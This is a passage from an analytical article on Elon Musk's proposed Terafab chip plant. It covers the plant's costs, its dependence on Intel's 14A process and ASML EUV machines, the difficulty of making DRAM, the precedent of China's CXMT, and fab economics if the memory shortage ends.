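Money is also a constraint. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimated that two-nanometer logic capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion, up from about $16 billion at five nanometers. At that rate, $16.8 billion would pay for capacity of about 29,000 wafers a month, with nothing left for memory or packaging. Intel's 14A process will probably cost more.

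SpaceX's applications for tax relief suggest a slow start. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX predicts taxable property worth $176 million in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. The largest additions come in the 2030s. Taxable value isn't the same as spending, but a plant with $4.2 billion of taxable property would be small for a modern fab.

The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from ASML of the Netherlands. The Terafab project has told ASML that it might need up to 100 of them by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion, 吴 reported. That is more than twice the first-phase budget. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reported Musk's claim that ASML and others would speed up their deliveries. In December, however, 吴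 reported that at least one EUV machine due at the end of 2026 had been delayed to early 2027.

#### What relying on Intel concedes

By choosing Intel's 14A, Musk in effect accepts that a newcomer can't develop a leading logic process in time. That makes the plan more believable, because the Terafab doesn't have to repeat decades of research if Intel provides the process and some of the people who know how to use it.

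But it also weakens the case for owning a fab. The Terafab would replace Tesla's dependence on TSMC and Samsung with dependence on Intel, which has no obligation to stay. Keating (2026), in *Tesla Q126 Earnings Call Transcript*, pointed out that Intel had threatened to drop 14A only the year before. If Intel's process and engineers are good enough for the Terafab, Musk's companies could instead pay Intel to expand its own fabs and buy the chips from there. Intel would then have to handle the machines and staff, which it already knows how to do.

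Musk's supporters can point to his record. SpaceX and Tesla both succeeded in industries where established companies expected them to fail, and SpaceX has built very large data centers quickly. Suppliers have begun to take the Terafab more seriously. JRJ reported that the chief executive of Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, said the project was becoming real and might grow into a meaningful long-term market. But Bloomberg noted at the launch that Musk had no background in chip production and a history of overpromising, in a passage quoted in Parekh's *Elon Musk boosts SpaceX/xAI pre-IPO story with 'Terafab'*.

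Most things in that history arrived late, but this fab could be late and still be useful. Musk expects Tesla's shortage to begin around 2029. If the Terafab took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, it would start production around the end of 2030, and Tesla would need supply contracts to cover at least the first year or two of the shortage the fab is supposed to prevent.

### Why DRAM is a separate craft

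Musk has a good reason to want to make memory as well as logic. HBM accounts for more than 60% of the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's Blackwell processor, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A fab that made only logic would leave Musk's companies buying the most expensive part from someone else.

Experience making logic chips helps only partly with making DRAM. Both kinds of fab print patterns on silicon, etch them and add thin films. Many of their machines come from the same suppliers, but the fabs use them to build very different things.

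A DRAM chip consists mainly of billions of cells, each with a capacitor that holds the charge and a transistor that opens and closes the path to it. How much charge a capacitor can hold depends on its surface area. As cells shrink, each capacitor has less room on the chip, so makers build it as a very tall, narrow cylinder. They etch billions of deep holes, line each one with a conductor, add an insulating film a few millionths of a millimeter thick and add a second conductor. If a hole bends, touches its neighbor or gets an uneven film, the cell may lose its charge too soon.

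| | Logic | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Main structure | Many different circuits made of transistors | Billions of almost identical cells |
| Hardest part | Fast transistors joined by many layers of wiring | Tall capacitors, and transistors that hardly leak |
| Machines that matter most | EUV lithography for many of the finest layers | Deep etching and very even thin films, with fewer EUV layers |
| Common answer to defects | Switch off a faulty section or throw the chip away | Replace faulty rows and columns with spare ones |
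| How makers compete | Speed and efficiency of a customer's design | Cost per gigabyte of a standard product |

The last difference may matter most to a newcomer. Tesla can still use its own logic chips if they cost too much, because they run its software and nobody else sells them. Standard memory from an inefficient fab has no such advantage to make up for its higher cost. JRJ noted that Samsung spent twenty years bringing its DRAM costs down to their current level.

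HBM adds the work of connecting and stacking the chips, which makers of conventional DRAM have needed years to master.

DRAM makers also hold thousands of patents on cells, capacitors and ways of making them. A newcomer has to buy licenses, design around the patents or expect lawsuits.

In April, Keating asked where the Terafab would get its memory process. Intel has none to offer. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) considered two possible sources, a partnership with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, or in-house development. In-house development would be slow. A partnership would be faster, but one of the three companies would have to help create a large new competitor while it is making enormous profits from the shortage. It might agree if SpaceX paid for the plant and promised to buy the output. That would be close to paying for a supplier's expansion, a third option that Musk leaves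 out.

### CXMT, a newcomer that succeeded

CXMT shows that a new company can break into DRAM. The Chinese company was founded in 2016 and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its market share rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% by September 2026, and it made $18.6 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026.

CXMT started with a plan for a $7.2 billion plant that would process 125,000 wafers a month. The building was ready by mid-2017, and trial production began in 2018. CXMT was processing 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2019 and 40,000 in 2020. It reached about 240,000 at the end of 2025, nearly ten years after it was founded.

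If the Terafab matched that pace from its launch in March 2026, it would process 20,000 memory wafers a month in late 2029 and 240,000 in late 2035. Its reported target is 700,000 sometime after 2032.

CXMT also had help that the Terafab lacks. Investors linked to the government of Hefei, where CXMT is based, own 36.8% of the company, and China's national chip fund is also a shareholder. A state that wants a domestic memory industry can tolerate years of poor returns more easily than ordinary shareholders can. In 2023, South Korean authorities arrested ten former Samsung employees over the alleged theft of DRAM technology that had cost Samsung more than $1 billion to develop. CXMT allegedly used it to skip much of the usual development work. Musk's companies can hire experienced engineers, but they can't plan on using stolen technology to shorten development.

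The order in which CXMT developed its products is another warning for the Terafab. The company began with an older kind of phone memory, started selling DDR5 only around the beginning of 2025, and had reached small-scale trial production of HBM3E by September 2026, after ten years. To supply AI processors, the Terafab would need to make HBM, or something like it, almost from the start.

In some ways the Terafab has an easier task than CXMT did. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, but an American company can order them. SpaceX has far more cash than CXMT had in 2016, and its first customers could be Musk's own companies. These advantages might save a few years, but 700,000 wafers a month soon after 2032 still looks unlikely.

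### Why the United States?

Most DRAM comes from South Korea, and the most advanced logic comes from Taiwan. A war or blockade could cut off both, even for buyers with supply contracts. This is the best argument for an American fab, and it holds even if the 2026 shortage ends.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk told Dimon that no high-volume memory fab was operating in the United States and that the nearest one, Micron's in Idaho, would not reach volume production until 2028. But Musk hopes the Terafab will start that same year, so it will probably come later than the Idaho fab if Micron keeps to its schedule. Tesla could ask Micron, which already has a working DRAM process, for a share of the Idaho output.

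A factory in Texas would still depend on Dutch lithography machines and on Japanese equipment and materials. If those shipments stopped, it could keep running for a time, unlike a car factory waiting for Korean memory. But this protection is expensive. TSMC said in 2022 that buildings in Arizona cost four to five times as much as identical ones in Taiwan, and its founder, Morris Chang, thought the chips might cost at least 50% more to make. Tesla could easily pay 50% more for the $192 set of memory chips in a $40,000 car, but the same premium would be a serious disadvantage across millions of AI computers, in which memory is one of the largest costs.

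### If the shortage ends first

The Terafab can't relieve the shortage in 2026 or 2027, because it won't be making chips in volume in either year. It could start in the third quarter of 2028, but TrendForce expects DRAM prices to have begun falling by then. If the first phase reached 29,000 wafers a month and used 70% of them for memory, it would add about 1% to the world's present DRAM capacity.

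Before then, the Terafab could even make the shortage slightly worse. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also need EUV machines and other tools for their new fabs. If the Terafab takes delivery slots they would have used, these experienced makers will add memory capacity later, while Tesla is still learning how to make memory.

Falling prices would change what the plant is worth. Suppose it can make a gigabyte of DRAM for $6, of which $4 pays for the building and machines and $2 for materials, power and staff. (These costs are invented.)

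| Market price of a gigabyte | Result for the plant |
|---|---|
| $12, about what Apple reportedly paid in September 2026 | It saves $6 compared with buying |
| $4 | It should keep running but never earns back the full investment |
| $1.80, if prices fell by 85% | It would be cheaper to stop and buy memory elsewhere |

The middle case is the usual one in a memory glut. The owner has already spent the $4, so it keeps producing as long as the price covers the other $2.

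A company that kept building its fab through a slump, while others stopped, would be ready for the next shortage. But a buyer can also protect itself by signing long contracts during the slump, when suppliers with idle production lines will offer much better terms than they did in 2026.

SpaceX will see which way prices are going before it spends most of the money. It plans to put little property on the site before 2028. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's agreement with Grimes County lets it withdraw for any reason on 30 days' notice. It would then have to repay up to three years of the taxes it had avoided, minus what it had paid the county instead. With almost nothing built, leaving would cost it little more than the $10 million it owed the county upfront. The penalty grows as the plant does, so canceling would be cheapest in 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects memory to be scarcest and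 the case for building will look strongest.
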